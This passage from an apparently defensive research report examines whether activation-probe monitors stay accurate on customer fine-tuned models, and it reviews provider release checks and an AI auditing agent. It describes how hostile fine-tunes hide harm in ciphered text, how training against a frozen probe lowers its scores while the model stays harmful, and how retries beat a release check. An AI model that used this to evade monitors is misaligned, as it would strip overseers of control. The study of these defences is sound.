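The predictor helps a provider decide which cells to recheck. If the provider has time to recheck 30% of them, it would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops by following the predictor's ranking than by following the comparison rankings. The gain was smallest for an unfamiliar model, and a provider faces that case whenever it releases a new base model.

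The predictions are too imprecise to certify a monitor. In Duan's comparison of different inputs, the average error was about 0.025, half of the 0.05 drop that counts as large. A probe with a predicted loss of 0.03 could easily lose more than 0.05. The predictor also estimates changes in AUC, so it doesn't predict whether scores will shift past the alarm threshold.

Comparing the two models' activations does not solve the problem either. Tsatsos found no clear relationship between the angle of rotation and the change in a probe's AUC. When Shire and Kim compared Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity between their activations was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer tested, yet the false-alarm rate at the old threshold roughly tripled. Similarity did match the outcome in the autoencoder project, but that was only two cases.

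Measuring false alarms directly takes little more effort than using these proxies. Shire and Kim counted how many stored harmless prompts set off an alarm before and after each update. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this method flagged 93.6% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate on other prompts had at least doubled or halved, and correctly did not flag 88.6% of the rest. A check based on AUC flagged only 1.9% of the cases with such a change. Measuring recall still requires labelled harmful examples.

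## Building monitors that keep working across fine-tuned models

The frozen probes in most of these tests were fitted on a single model. But a provider that runs a fine-tuning service has many models, so it can fit one probe on several fine-tunes at once, hoping the probe will also work on the next customer's model.

### One probe for several fine-tunes

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested this approach and introduced the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR), which covers hostile customers who train a model to handle harmful content in disguised form.

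All the benchmark's models are fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The test set has six harmless models, trained for purposes such as general chat and questions about proteins, plus 57 small fine-tunes that each cover one subject of a standard knowledge test. It also has seven harmful models, each trained on a different disguise.

The researchers fitted a linear probe on activations from eight fine-tunes, four harmless and four harmful. In general terms, such a fit minimises a sum over models as well as examples:

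Σₘ Σᵢ loss(w·hₘᵢ + b, yᵢ)

Here hₘᵢ is model m's activation on example i, yᵢ is the example's label, and the loss is small when the score matches the label. The same w and b have to work for every model, so the fit avoids directions that are useful in one model and misleading in another.

The study compared this probe with a separate model (a 2024 Claude Sonnet) that read the text, with the fine-tuned model judging its own input, and with OpenAI's moderation classifier.

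| Monitor | Disguised harm caught, average of seven fine-tunes | Disguised harm caught, worst fine-tune | Accuracy on harmless fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted across fine-tunes | 99.4% | 96.8% | 99.6% to 100% |
| Separate model reading the text | 89.5% | 45.8% | 83.0% to 99.7% |
| Fine-tuned model judging itself | 96.4% | 87.4% | 86.0% to 99.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | under 0.1% | 0% | 65.9% to 99.8% |

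If the last column covers only harmless prompts, the probe's false-positive rate was between 0% and 0.4%, compared with up to 17% for the separate model and 14% for the fine-tuned model. But the benchmark also gives the harmless fine-tunes some openly harmful requests, so these figures may mix false alarms with missed harm. The researchers describe the probe's false-positive rates as "low to moderate", and they depend on the threshold.

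The fine-tuned model did fairly well as its own judge, probably because it had learned the disguise. However, a hostile customer could choose training data that corrupts the model's judgement. The separate model does not have this weakness, and a current model would probably do better than one from 2024.

Only three of the seven harmful fine-tunes were new to the probe, and it caught 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% of the disguised harm in them. Two of the three used variants of disguises from the fitting data. The researchers count the third as a new family, although it is closely related to some of the others.

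The benchmark also doesn't show that the probe detects harm. Every test prompt for the harmful fine-tunes was both disguised and harmful, because the researchers didn't define harmless use of these models. A probe that only recognised disguised text would have caught just as much. The researchers found about 100 independent directions that each separated disguised text from ordinary text almost perfectly. They conclude that the model represents harm in many directions, but the same result could arise if the two kinds of text differ in many ways unrelated to harm.

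A provider might want to flag all disguised text, since few honest customers need it. But the probe could also flag customers whose data only looks unusual. On the protein models, accuracy was at least 99.9%, which is reassuring about that risk.

### Reconciling CIFR with the staleness results

Duan found that frozen probes often became unreliable after ordinary fine-tuning, while the CIFR probe worked on models that weren't used to fit it. Both results can be true, because the studies fitted their probes on different data, to detect different things, and tested them differently.

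The fitting data is probably the most important difference. Adding a second customer to the earlier two-activation example shows why. In that example, harmless prompts stayed around (0, 0) while fine-tuning customer A's model rotated the centre of the harmful prompts from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.87). Suppose customer B's fine-tuning rotates the centre the other way, to (0.5, −0.87). A probe fitted on the base model alone uses w = (1, 0). A probe fitted on the base model and customer A's model uses the direction halfway between their two harmful-prompt centres, w = (0.87, 0.5).

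| Model | AUC, probe fitted on the base model | AUC, probe fitted on the base model and A |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Customer A | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Customer B | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The second probe is slightly less accurate than the frozen probe on the base model but much more accurate on customer A's model. On customer B's model, it is less accurate than the frozen probe and no better than guessing. Fitting a probe across fine-tuned models therefore helps when the next customer's training changes the model in a similar way to the training in the fitting set.

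One CIFR result supports this explanation. When fitted only on undisguised examples, the probe had limited ability to detect disguised harm. Adding examples from one family of disguises greatly improved detection, and adding more families improved it further.

Duan's most fragile monitor also had a harder target than CIFR's. It had to detect personal data in otherwise closely matched passages, a much finer distinction than the one between disguised harmful requests and ordinary prompts. Duan measured how much accuracy a probe lost when the model changed, whereas CIFR measured how well a probe worked after its designers had seen eight fine-tunes. Duan's models had 2 and 7 billion parameters, and CIFR's had 70 billion.

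A more direct test would be to fit Duan's personal-data probe on several ordinary fine-tunes and try it on others. Neither study did this, so although CIFR is good evidence for the method, it is weak evidence that the method would fix the monitors that failed in Duan's benchmark.

### Probes built from reference examples

Another approach is to make the probe depend less on any one model's activations. Bakker and Louizos do this with a fixed set of reference prompts, called anchors. They describe each new prompt by the angle between its activations, h, and those of each anchor, a:

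angle = arccos(h·a / (‖h‖ ‖a‖))

A probe that uses 300 anchors takes 300 angles as input regardless of the model's size, so it can even run on a model from a different family.

These probes lost less AUC after fine-tuning than ordinary probes did. In the tests where ordinary probes lost between 0.048 and 0.098, anchored probes lost 0.033 to 0.042 on the smaller Qwen model and at most 0.012 on the larger one. But each of these anchored probes combined six layers, while the figures for ordinary probes are averages over six separate single-layer probes. Anchored probes that used only one layer did worse than ordinary ones on the larger model, losing 0.065 to 0.130. Some of the benefit may therefore come from combining layers, which a provider could do without anchors.

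Bakker and Louizos kept the anchors' activations from the original model. Recomputing them on the fine-tuned model should help if fine-tuning shifts the activations of anchors and new prompts in the same way, but it gave no consistent improvement. These tests measured only AUC, so a provider would still have to check the alarm threshold.

Anchored probes can also fail when the model still encodes the signal they were trained to detect. Bakker and Louizos tested probes that predict whether a model's solution to a maths problem will be correct. Probes moved from other models had an AUC of 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe fitted directly on that model reached 0.79. A customer fine-tune is much closer to its base model than GPT-OSS-20B is to the other models in that test, so such a complete failure is less likely. A provider still cannot rule it out without testing.

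Leask and Al Moubayed instead rewrite an existing probe in terms of examples. They express its direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations, with no loss of performance on the task:

w ≈ c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … + c₁₀h₁₀

In principle, a provider could rebuild the probe without labeling anything new by running the same ten examples through a customer's model and applying the old weights to the new activations. In the example above, w = (1, 0) is the activation of a typical harmful prompt, (1, 0), minus that of a typical harmless one, (0, 0). On customer A's model, the same subtraction gives (0.5, 0.87), the correct direction for the probe.

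The method works as long as fine-tuning transforms the activations in a simple way. Leask and Al Moubayed found that simple transformations partly explain why some probes work poorly on fine-tuned models. The method may therefore not fix every failing probe, which matters to a provider that has to vouch for every customer's model.

### Training on the property a probe detects

The changes to activations described so far have mostly been side effects of training for something else. Training can also act directly on the property that a probe detects, and two studies did this on purpose, using probes as a training signal to make models safer.

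*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) started with two models that readily comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusals. At each step, the model wrote replies and a probe scored each token. Training with a single probe minimised the average of

max(0, 1 + z)

where z is the probe's score before the sigmoid, and a positive z means harmful. The loss reaches zero once every token scores −1 or lower. A second term kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary conversations.

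When the researchers kept the probe frozen, the loss fell to zero but the model stayed harmful, never scoring below 0.40 on a standard harmfulness test that runs from 0 to 1. Training had shifted the activations of harmful and harmless replies in the same direction, so the two groups stayed separable but the harmful replies fell below the frozen probe's threshold.

When the researchers instead kept updating the probe on the model as it changed, harmfulness fell substantially. The same method raised Qwen3-14B's score on a test of honesty under pressure from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75.

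The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the trained models. The table shows the new probes' AUC for detecting harmfulness at the best layer. Each range covers models trained against one linear probe and models trained against a set of 16 non-linear probes.

| Probe used in training | Mistral 7B, new probe | Llama 3 8B, new probe |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.85 to 0.88 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
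| Continuously updated | 0.85 to 0.87 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Refitted from scratch after each step | 0.84 to 0.88 | 0.86 to 0.90 |

The new probes worked almost as well as those on the original models, which is good news for a provider that can refit its probes. In the second row, new probes reached an AUC of up to 0.90 on models whose harmful replies the frozen probe had stopped flagging, so the refitted figure does not describe how well a monitor works if the provider has not refitted it.

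A refitted probe can also have a high AUC but detect something different from the original probe. The retrained Llama model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a harmless recipe for a "bomb dish". A new probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so some of the remaining signal seems to track the topic rather than the harm.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, found that refitting does not always restore accuracy. They had Gemma-3-1B write several replies to toxic comments, then used preference fine-tuning to favour the least toxic ones, which they picked with either a text classifier or one or more probes. Before fine-tuning, 23% of the model's replies were toxic. The frozen probes in the table were fitted before fine-tuning and were not used in it.

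| What chose the preferred replies | Toxic replies after training | AUC, frozen probes | AUC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The first row is closest to what an ordinary customer might do, since it involves no access to the provider's probes. The probes also performed worst there, and refitting them lowered their performance further. One possible reason is a shortage of toxic examples. Wehner and Fritz normally fitted each probe on 500 replies, and at a toxicity rate of 11% only about 55 would be toxic. But they ran each experiment once and describe the results as noisy, so the gap between 0.866 and 0.770 may not be reliable.

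Frozen probes did much better in Wehner and Fritz's study than in the 2026 study, probably because the training used them differently. Wehner and Fritz used the probes only to choose between finished replies. In the 2026 study, training adjusted the weights to lower the probe's score, and shifting the activations was an easy way to do that. Wehner and Fritz also tried penalising the probe's score directly during supervised training on toxic comments. This lowered the AUC of the probes used in training from 0.974 to 0.942 with one probe, and to 0.958 with ten. They think the scores mostly fell together, in which case a new threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

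A provider that uses a probe to repair a customer's model should not rely on the same frozen probe to show that the repair worked. More generally, a determined attacker can train a model to defeat a monitor, which limits what a provider can guarantee about a hostile customer.

### Costs and blind spots of four designs

A provider that wants to monitor customer fine-tunes has four main options.

| Design | Main cost | Main blind spot |
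|---|---|---|
| Refit the probe for each customer | Examples to run, and sometimes label, for every model | Harms and disguises missing from the examples |
| Fit one probe across many fine-tunes | Building a varied set of fine-tunes, including hostile ones | Training that changes the model in an unfamiliar way |
| Run the unmodified base model alongside | A second pass over all traffic | Content that only the customer's model understands |
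| Rely on a text classifier | Running a separate, usually smaller, model on all traffic | Disguised content and unfamiliar vocabulary |

Refitting a probe on the fine-tuned model requires the fewest assumptions about how fine-tuning changed the model. If the probe reads user prompts, the provider can reuse its existing labels, because a request for malware is the same request whichever model receives it. If the probe reads answers, the provider needs new labels to refit it on replies from the customer's model.

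A full refit of the probe may not be necessary. Duan proposes trying realignment first, then recalibrating the scores, then fitting a small classifier on a few labelled examples, and refitting the whole probe only as a last resort. In Duan's tests realignment always met the standard for repair, so it is unclear whether the later steps work. Even a full refit would not catch everything. The CIFR probe fitted only on undisguised examples had limited success with disguised harm, and a provider that refits only on undisguised examples should expect the same problem.

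Fitting a probe across many fine-tunes moves most of the work to the start. The provider doesn't have to refit it for each new customer, but still has to check it on that customer's model and rebuild the set of fine-tunes for each new base model. CIFR needed only eight fine-tunes, but all the harmful ones involved the same general kind of misuse.

Running the unmodified base model alongside the fine-tuned one avoids stale probes altogether. The base model processes the customer's traffic and the original probe reads its activations, so any given text gets the same score as before fine-tuning. If the service uses low-rank adapters, the base model's weights are already in memory. The base model still needs its own forward pass, because the two models' activations diverge after the first adapted layer. But that pass can stop at the layer the probe reads, which is halfway through the model for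 Google's cyber-misuse probe.

The drawback is that the base model lacks the customer's training. If a customer has taught the fine-tuned model to disguise harmful content, the base model may represent that content as merely odd or innocent text. CIFR did not test a base-model probe, but its separate judge, which also lacked the customer's training, detected 45.8% of the harmful content under one disguise and 80.7% under another.

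A text classifier has the same weakness, and CIFR's worst result came from one. As Duan points out, a text classifier also cannot detect anything in the model's internal state that has not yet appeared in the text. But it can be much smaller than the base model, and the provider can use the same one for every customer.

Which way of keeping a probe accurate takes the least compute depends on how much the customer uses the model. Google's researchers fitted their probe on 3,175 examples, and checking recall and false alarms to reasonable precision takes about 1,750 more. Refitting and checking a prompt probe therefore takes roughly 4,900 passes through the customer's model for each harm. Running the base model alongside takes one extra pass per exchange. If the texts are of similar length, refitting takes less compute once a customer sends more than about 4,900 exchanges.

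This calculation leaves out hostile customers, for whom neither option is enough alone. A probe fitted across hostile fine-tunes catches some of the disguised content that a text classifier misses, and the classifier keeps working when training shifts the probe's scores. Running both makes sense for customers whose intentions the provider cannot judge, although a disguise the probe was not fitted on could still get past both.

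## How providers check customer models before release

Besides monitoring a customer's model in use, a provider can test it once, when training ends, and refuse to serve it if the results are bad. OpenAI and Microsoft both run such checks on customer fine-tunes and publish an outline of how the checks work.

### OpenAI's 13 categories

When a fine-tuning job finishes, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories of content. Eight cover forms of hate, harassment, violence, sexual content and self-harm. The other five cover help with illicit acts (OpenAI's example is how to shoplift), propaganda, advice that breaks OpenAI's policies, and two levels of sensitive data.

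OpenAI sets a pass threshold for each category in advance. If too many test examples in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed, so that the customer can change the training data and try again. OpenAI's guide omits the thresholds, the number of test examples and the test prompts. Keeping them private makes it harder to train a model to pass, but outsiders can't tell whether a model that passed answers 1% of harmful requests or 10%.

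The test appears as "refusals_v3" in error messages that customers quoted on OpenAI's developer forum, so it probably measures mainly whether the model still refuses harmful requests. A log that one customer posted in the February 2026 thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows that the system creates the finished model before testing it.

OpenAI's guide does not specify whether the test uses the customer's own system prompt. This matters because Dubiński and colleagues found models that behaved well on standard questions but badly on prompts resembling their training data. The guide also describes testing "the resulting model" but does not mention the earlier checkpoints that customers can use.

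OpenAI wrote in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that it "continuously" ran automated safety evaluations on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them. This suggests that OpenAI repeats the tests after release, although the guide describes only the one at the end of training. Repeating them would make sense even if a model's weights never change, because the provider may have written a better test since the model passed.

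OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations. However, it scheduled its hosted evaluation tool to close on November 30, 2026, and now points customers to Promptfoo, an outside tool.

### Microsoft's checks on the data and the model

Microsoft checks the training file before it checks the fine-tuned model. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes both checks and dates from when GPT-4o was the most advanced model its customers could fine-tune. Microsoft first scans the file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails before training starts.

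After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and checks the replies for the same four kinds of harm, using the same testing approach as for its base models. If the model produces harmful content above an acceptable rate, the customer can't deploy it, gets a message naming the categories it failed, and isn't charged for the training run. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have their own content filtering settings.

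Microsoft runs these evaluations in a private workspace for each customer and keeps only the final verdict, deployable or not deployable. It doesn't store the training data in connection with the evaluation. This suits customers with confidential records, such as hospitals and banks, but the provider loses information it may want later. Suppose the limit is harmful content in 5% of test conversations, and two models produce it in 0.5% and 4.9%. Microsoft would log both as deployable. If it later lowered the limit to 3%, it couldn't tell from the log which model exceeded the new limit and would have to test both again.

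OpenAI screens training files too, and customers of both companies complain that they can't predict the result. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a file as unsafe for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, although the same file worked for GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged nothing. A Microsoft customer described a similar experience in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*. The data included dialogue from films and television, and Microsoft's tool did not identify which rows caused the rejection.

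These are individual complaints, but a test by Egler and colleagues supports the suspicion that screening individual examples catches the wrong files. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of their hostile training sets, but it flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, a public dataset for making models more helpful. Two of the hostile sets contained HelpSteer examples. In the one that hid a small amount of bad data among them, the tool flagged none of the bad data.

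File screening can also hinder customers who are trying to keep their models safe. Qi and colleagues found that adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data helps preserve safety behaviour, but a forum user warned in the February thread that OpenAI's initial scan may reject files containing such examples.

### Risks outside the published categories

The two companies' lists of harms overlap only partly, and both leave out several risks that fine-tuning can create.

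| Risk | OpenAI's 13 categories | Microsoft's four categories |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm | Named | Named |
| Help with crime | Named | Not named |
| Misuse of sensitive data | Named | Not named |
| Help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons | Only as part of "illicit" | Not named |
| Insecure code that the user did not ask for | Not named | Not named |
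| Harm that appears only in disguised text or after a trigger | Not named | Not named |
| Loss of accuracy in an activation monitor | Not named | Not named |

The fourth row includes the harms that Google and Anthropic built their probes to detect. A fine-tune could pass Microsoft's published test without being asked about malware. OpenAI's "illicit" category is broader, but with a single pass threshold for all crime, a model could pass despite a serious weakness in one area. If a test had 100 illicit requests and only three concerned biological weapons, a model that answered those three and refused the rest would have a failure rate of 3%.

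According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, separate classifiers for dangerous biology and chemistry sort requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and usually loses access to the model if it continues for another seven days. But every model that OpenAI listed for fine-tuning on its own platform is older than GPT-5, so the published description does not cover them.

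A fixed set of questions is also poor at finding harm that depends on context. All eight of Egler and colleagues' hostile models passed the checks OpenAI had in place in 2025. A model-level test of internal features, such as the movement along trait directions that Nghiem and colleagues measured, might catch some of these models, but neither company mentions using one.

Neither company's description of its checks mentions testing an activation monitor on a customer's model, nor do Google's and Anthropic's papers on their probes. Any of these companies may run such tests without publishing them, since details of a monitor could help people evade it. But the published material gives customers and regulators no evidence that the checks cover the monitors.

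Adding the monitors to the release check would take little extra work. The provider already sends harmful requests through the finished model and judges the replies. If it also recorded the frozen probe's score on each exchange, it could calculate recall for those harms at the existing alarm threshold. The judgements could also serve as labels for a probe that scores replies. The provider would still need harmless examples to measure false alarms, and the result would cover only the harms in the test.

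### When the test itself changes

A customer's model can fail because the test changed or broke. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a forum thread from 2025, a customer reported that a version of GPT-4.1 mini fine-tuned to turn questions about data into analysis plans had failed OpenAI's safety evaluation. The customer then repeated an earlier job whose model had passed, with the same dataset, random seed and settings, and the resulting model failed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, and that customers might have to wait a day or two before retrying a rejected job.

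A related thread, *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, contains the same announcement. A customer asked for release notes explaining the problem and the fix, but the person who posted the announcement had nothing more to share. Another customer reported that the error still occurred after the update.

The fix suggests a fault on OpenAI's side, but a result can also flip by chance. Suppose a category has 100 test prompts and the provider allows up to five failures. A model that gives a harmful answer 5% of the time will pass about 62% of the time and fail the other 38%. Safer models can run into the same problem because they have to pass in every category. If a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time in each of 13 categories, it has a 98.5% chance of passing any one of them. If the results are independent, its chance of passing all 13 is

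0.985¹³ ≈ 0.82

Nearly one run in five would therefore end in rejection, even though the model was well under the limit everywhere. OpenAI may use more prompts or a looser threshold, but the result of any pass-or-fail test depends partly on chance when a model is near the limit.

To tell these causes apart, a provider needs to track versions of the test as well as the model. It would store each result with its scores and the versions of the prompts, grader and thresholds used. It would also keep a few reference models with known scores and rerun them whenever any part of the test changed. If the reference models' scores changed, the cause would be the test. If they stayed the same and only the customer's model did worse, the provider would have reason to examine that model. The name "refusals_v3" suggests that OpenAI numbers its test versions, but customers can't see what changed between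 the second and third.

An activation monitor needs the same records, plus the version of the probe. Keeping only the verdict, as Microsoft does, would not be enough.

The release check also has to run reliably. In February 2026 it stopped with internal errors after three attempts, and customers who had trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on unrelated harmless data reported failed jobs. Another customer had the same problem later that year with GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, according to *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*. In the February log, the job's status became "failed" when the test could not finish. This default is safer than releasing untested models during an outage, but it delays honest customers, and pressure from them may tempt a provider to waive the test.

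### An agent that audits the whole job

In a standard release check, every model gets the same questions. In October 2025, Egler, Schulman and Carlini instead tried an AI agent that investigates each fine-tuning job and chooses its own questions. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, had access to the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned version.

The agent could read single training examples or get a summary of the whole file from another model. It could ask both models the same question and compare their answers, and it could write and run Python code. It could also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests as written, or adapt the requests to any pattern it had noticed in the training data. At the end, it gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

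The researchers tested the agent on the eight hostile and five harmless fine-tunes they had made through OpenAI's service. They ran 20 independent audits of each model with each combination of tools, more than 1,400 in total. The table shows the share of audits of hostile models in which the agent caught the model, at three false-positive rates.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
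|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus the adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus a summary of the whole file | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The check in the first row is the closest to an ordinary release check, and it caught the hostile model in fewer than a fifth of audits at a 1% false-positive rate. Adapting the benchmark to the training data more than doubled the detection rate compared with reading the data and asking questions. With every tool, the agent caught the hostile model in 90 of 160 audits (56.2%). It caught each of the eight hostile models at least once, but did worst on one whose training data contained no visible sign of harm.

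The 56.2% detection rate is less reliable than it looks. Adding Python raised detection from 4.2% to 56.2% at a 1% false-positive rate, but only from 59.5% to 60.1% at 5%. Python may help the agent decode disguised text, but if that explained the jump, detection should have risen more at 5% too. The small sample is a more likely explanation. Each combination of tools had only 100 harmless audits, so a 1% false-positive rate means one false alarm, and one or two unusually high scores can move the threshold enough to change the detection rate by tens of percentage points.

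The false-positive rate is equally uncertain. One false alarm in 100 independent trials would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03% to 5.4%. The real uncertainty is greater because the 100 audits covered only five models and the researchers chose the threshold using the same audits they used to measure the result.

Combining several audits may be a better way to avoid false alarms. In one experiment, ten agents audited each job, and another agent read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. The agents could only inspect the training data and question the models. With no false positives, the group flagged 49.4% of the audits that involved hostile jobs, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools.

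Detection also depends on which model does the auditing. With the same two tools, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, and the open-weight Qwen 2.5 72B was too weak to draw harmful answers out of the hostile models. The researchers used Sonnet because Claude Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse to work with explicit disguised text or questions about weapons of mass destruction. A provider that wants to audit with its strongest model may therefore need a version with fewer restrictions. Today's models are far more capable than Sonnet 4 and would probably catch more, but hostile customers can use them too. The researchers failed to mislead the auditor with distracting training examples, though they expect that a more skilled attacker might succeed.

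### Accidental damage and the false alarms it causes

The agent had particular trouble with harmless training that had slightly weakened a model's safety behaviour. With better tools, it found more of this damage and gave the harmless models higher scores. This probably explains why its overall AUC for separating the two groups fell from 0.865 with the adapted benchmark to 0.811 with the full set of tools.

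Part of the difficulty comes from how the researchers set up the task. They asked the agent to judge how dangerous the fine-tuned model was, based on whether it refused harmful requests, whether its harmful answers would be useful to someone, and how far any misalignment spread. But they graded the agent's scores by whether the training data was hostile. If ordinary data had damaged a model's refusals and the agent correctly reported this, the report counted as a false positive.

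One of the five harmless labels may also have been wrong. The researchers labeled a GPT-4o model trained on the educational insecure code harmless before Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment in a GPT-4.1 model trained on such examples. In another case, the agent was probably mistaken. It gave high scores to a model trained on a public dataset about proteins and disease because it read the data as false medical information.

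A provider could reduce the confusion by asking for two scores, one for how much safety the model has lost and one for how likely the customer is to have intended the loss. It could then use the first score to make decisions about the model and the second to make decisions about the account. Egler and colleagues did not test this.

### Ten thousand jobs with twenty hostile ones

Most fine-tuning customers presumably have no bad intentions, and this makes even a low false-positive rate expensive. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are hostile. At the published rates, the agent's results would be:

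hostile jobs caught: 20 × 0.562 ≈ 11

false alarms: 9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The check would flag about 111 jobs. If the provider blocked all of them, it would turn away roughly nine honest customers for each hostile one, and nine hostile models would still go into service.

The outcome depends heavily on the false-positive rate, which the study measured least well. If the true rate were 5%, there would be about 500 false alarms, and about one flagged job in 40 would be hostile. If it were 0.1% with the same detection rate, there would be ten false alarms, and slightly more than half of the flagged jobs would be hostile.

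This makes the agent better suited to choosing which jobs a person should review than to blocking jobs by itself. Reviewing 111 jobs is feasible, but reviewing 10,000 probably is not. An audit with access to the training data and both models took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning job. Auditing all 10,000 jobs that way would cost about $10,000, and more with the full set of tools.

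A hostile customer can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, the chance that at least one of three attempts would get through is

1 − 0.562³ ≈ 82%

The attempts wouldn't be fully independent, since the agent caught some kinds of hostile training much more reliably than others. But the example shows that a release check has to be part of a wider system. A provider may prevent the second and third attempts if it bans the customer after the first detection and can recognise them when they open a new account. If the provider only returns an error message, a hostile customer can use the message to improve the next attempt.

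### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

A provider can avoid this problem by not letting customers fine-tune its models. OpenAI is phasing out customer fine-tuning, although it has not presented the decision as a safety measure.

On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027, but OpenAI won't add new models or features to the platform before then. In an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), the company said it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning" because newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and prompting them is cheaper and faster.

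Existing fine-tunes stay in service until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI shut off the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano on October 23, 2026, as part of a larger shutdown (Digital Matters, *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23*, 2026). It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tunes, on January 14, 2027. A customer who trains a model on the last possible day can use it for about a week. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, so a few fine-tunes could last longer.

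Retirement is a useful safeguard because it doesn't depend on finding the bad models first. It removes hostile fine-tunes that passed every check, as well as harmless-looking ones whose refusals had weakened without anyone noticing. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models. A customer who switches to it and relies on prompts will be using the weights OpenAI tested, and a probe fitted on those weights won't be stale. Customers who can't get what they need from prompting will have to look for another provider.

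### Closed models that customers can still fine-tune

Several companies still offered fine-tuning of closed models in late 2026, but few OpenAI models were available, mostly to existing customers.

| Provider | Closed models | Who can train them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini | Existing customers, until at least April 2027 |
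| Microsoft | GPT-5, by reinforcement fine-tuning | Customers whom Microsoft approves |
| Google | Gemini models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google Cloud customers |
| Amazon | Nova models | AWS customers |

Sawers also listed Anthropic's Claude as available for fine-tuning through Amazon Bedrock in May 2026, but did not say which version. The model Anthropic opened to fine-tuning there in 2024 was Claude 3 Haiku, which is now several generations old.

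Microsoft has been extending its fine-tuning service while OpenAI winds its own down. A Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (February 2026) that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of those two models. Microsoft then planned to serve them until the end of March 2027, but by June 2026 it had moved the date to October 1, 2027. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and o4-mini models are due to run until mid-October 2027.

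Under the June schedule, Microsoft's fine-tunes stay available for a year after their base models retire. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were all due to retire as base models in October 2026. This gap makes a monitor on the fine-tunes harder to maintain, because realignment also requires the base model. The provider has to keep a working copy of a model it no longer sells, along with the test sets, the original probe and someone who knows how to use them, for a shrinking group of customers. OpenAI avoids this by retiring base models and their fine-tunes together.

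GPT-5 is the most capable OpenAI model on the list and has the tightest access. Microsoft moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from preview to general availability in May 2026, but customers still have to apply (Microsoft, 2026). Approving customers individually is a compromise between opening the service to everyone and withdrawing it. The provider can learn who the customer is and what the model is for, which it can't determine by checking the model's weights before release. Individual approval also keeps the number of models small enough to test each one thoroughly.

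One company's withdrawal matters less to customers who don't need a particular closed model. *Together Post-Training*, a service Together AI announced around November 2026, trains open-weight models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and the customer owns the result. Thinking Machines Lab offers a similar service, Tinker. A hostile customer can also download an open-weight model and fine-tune it privately, without any provider's release check.

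## When European rules require a modified model to be assessed again

OpenAI and Microsoft designed their own release checks and can change them at will. In the European Union, the AI Act adds legal duties, including a requirement that companies with the most advanced models keep assessing those models' risks after release. A customer who fine-tunes such a model almost never takes on these duties, which stay with the company that released the base model. However, no European rule expressly requires that company to retest a monitor on each customer's version.

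### Legal duties for general-purpose models

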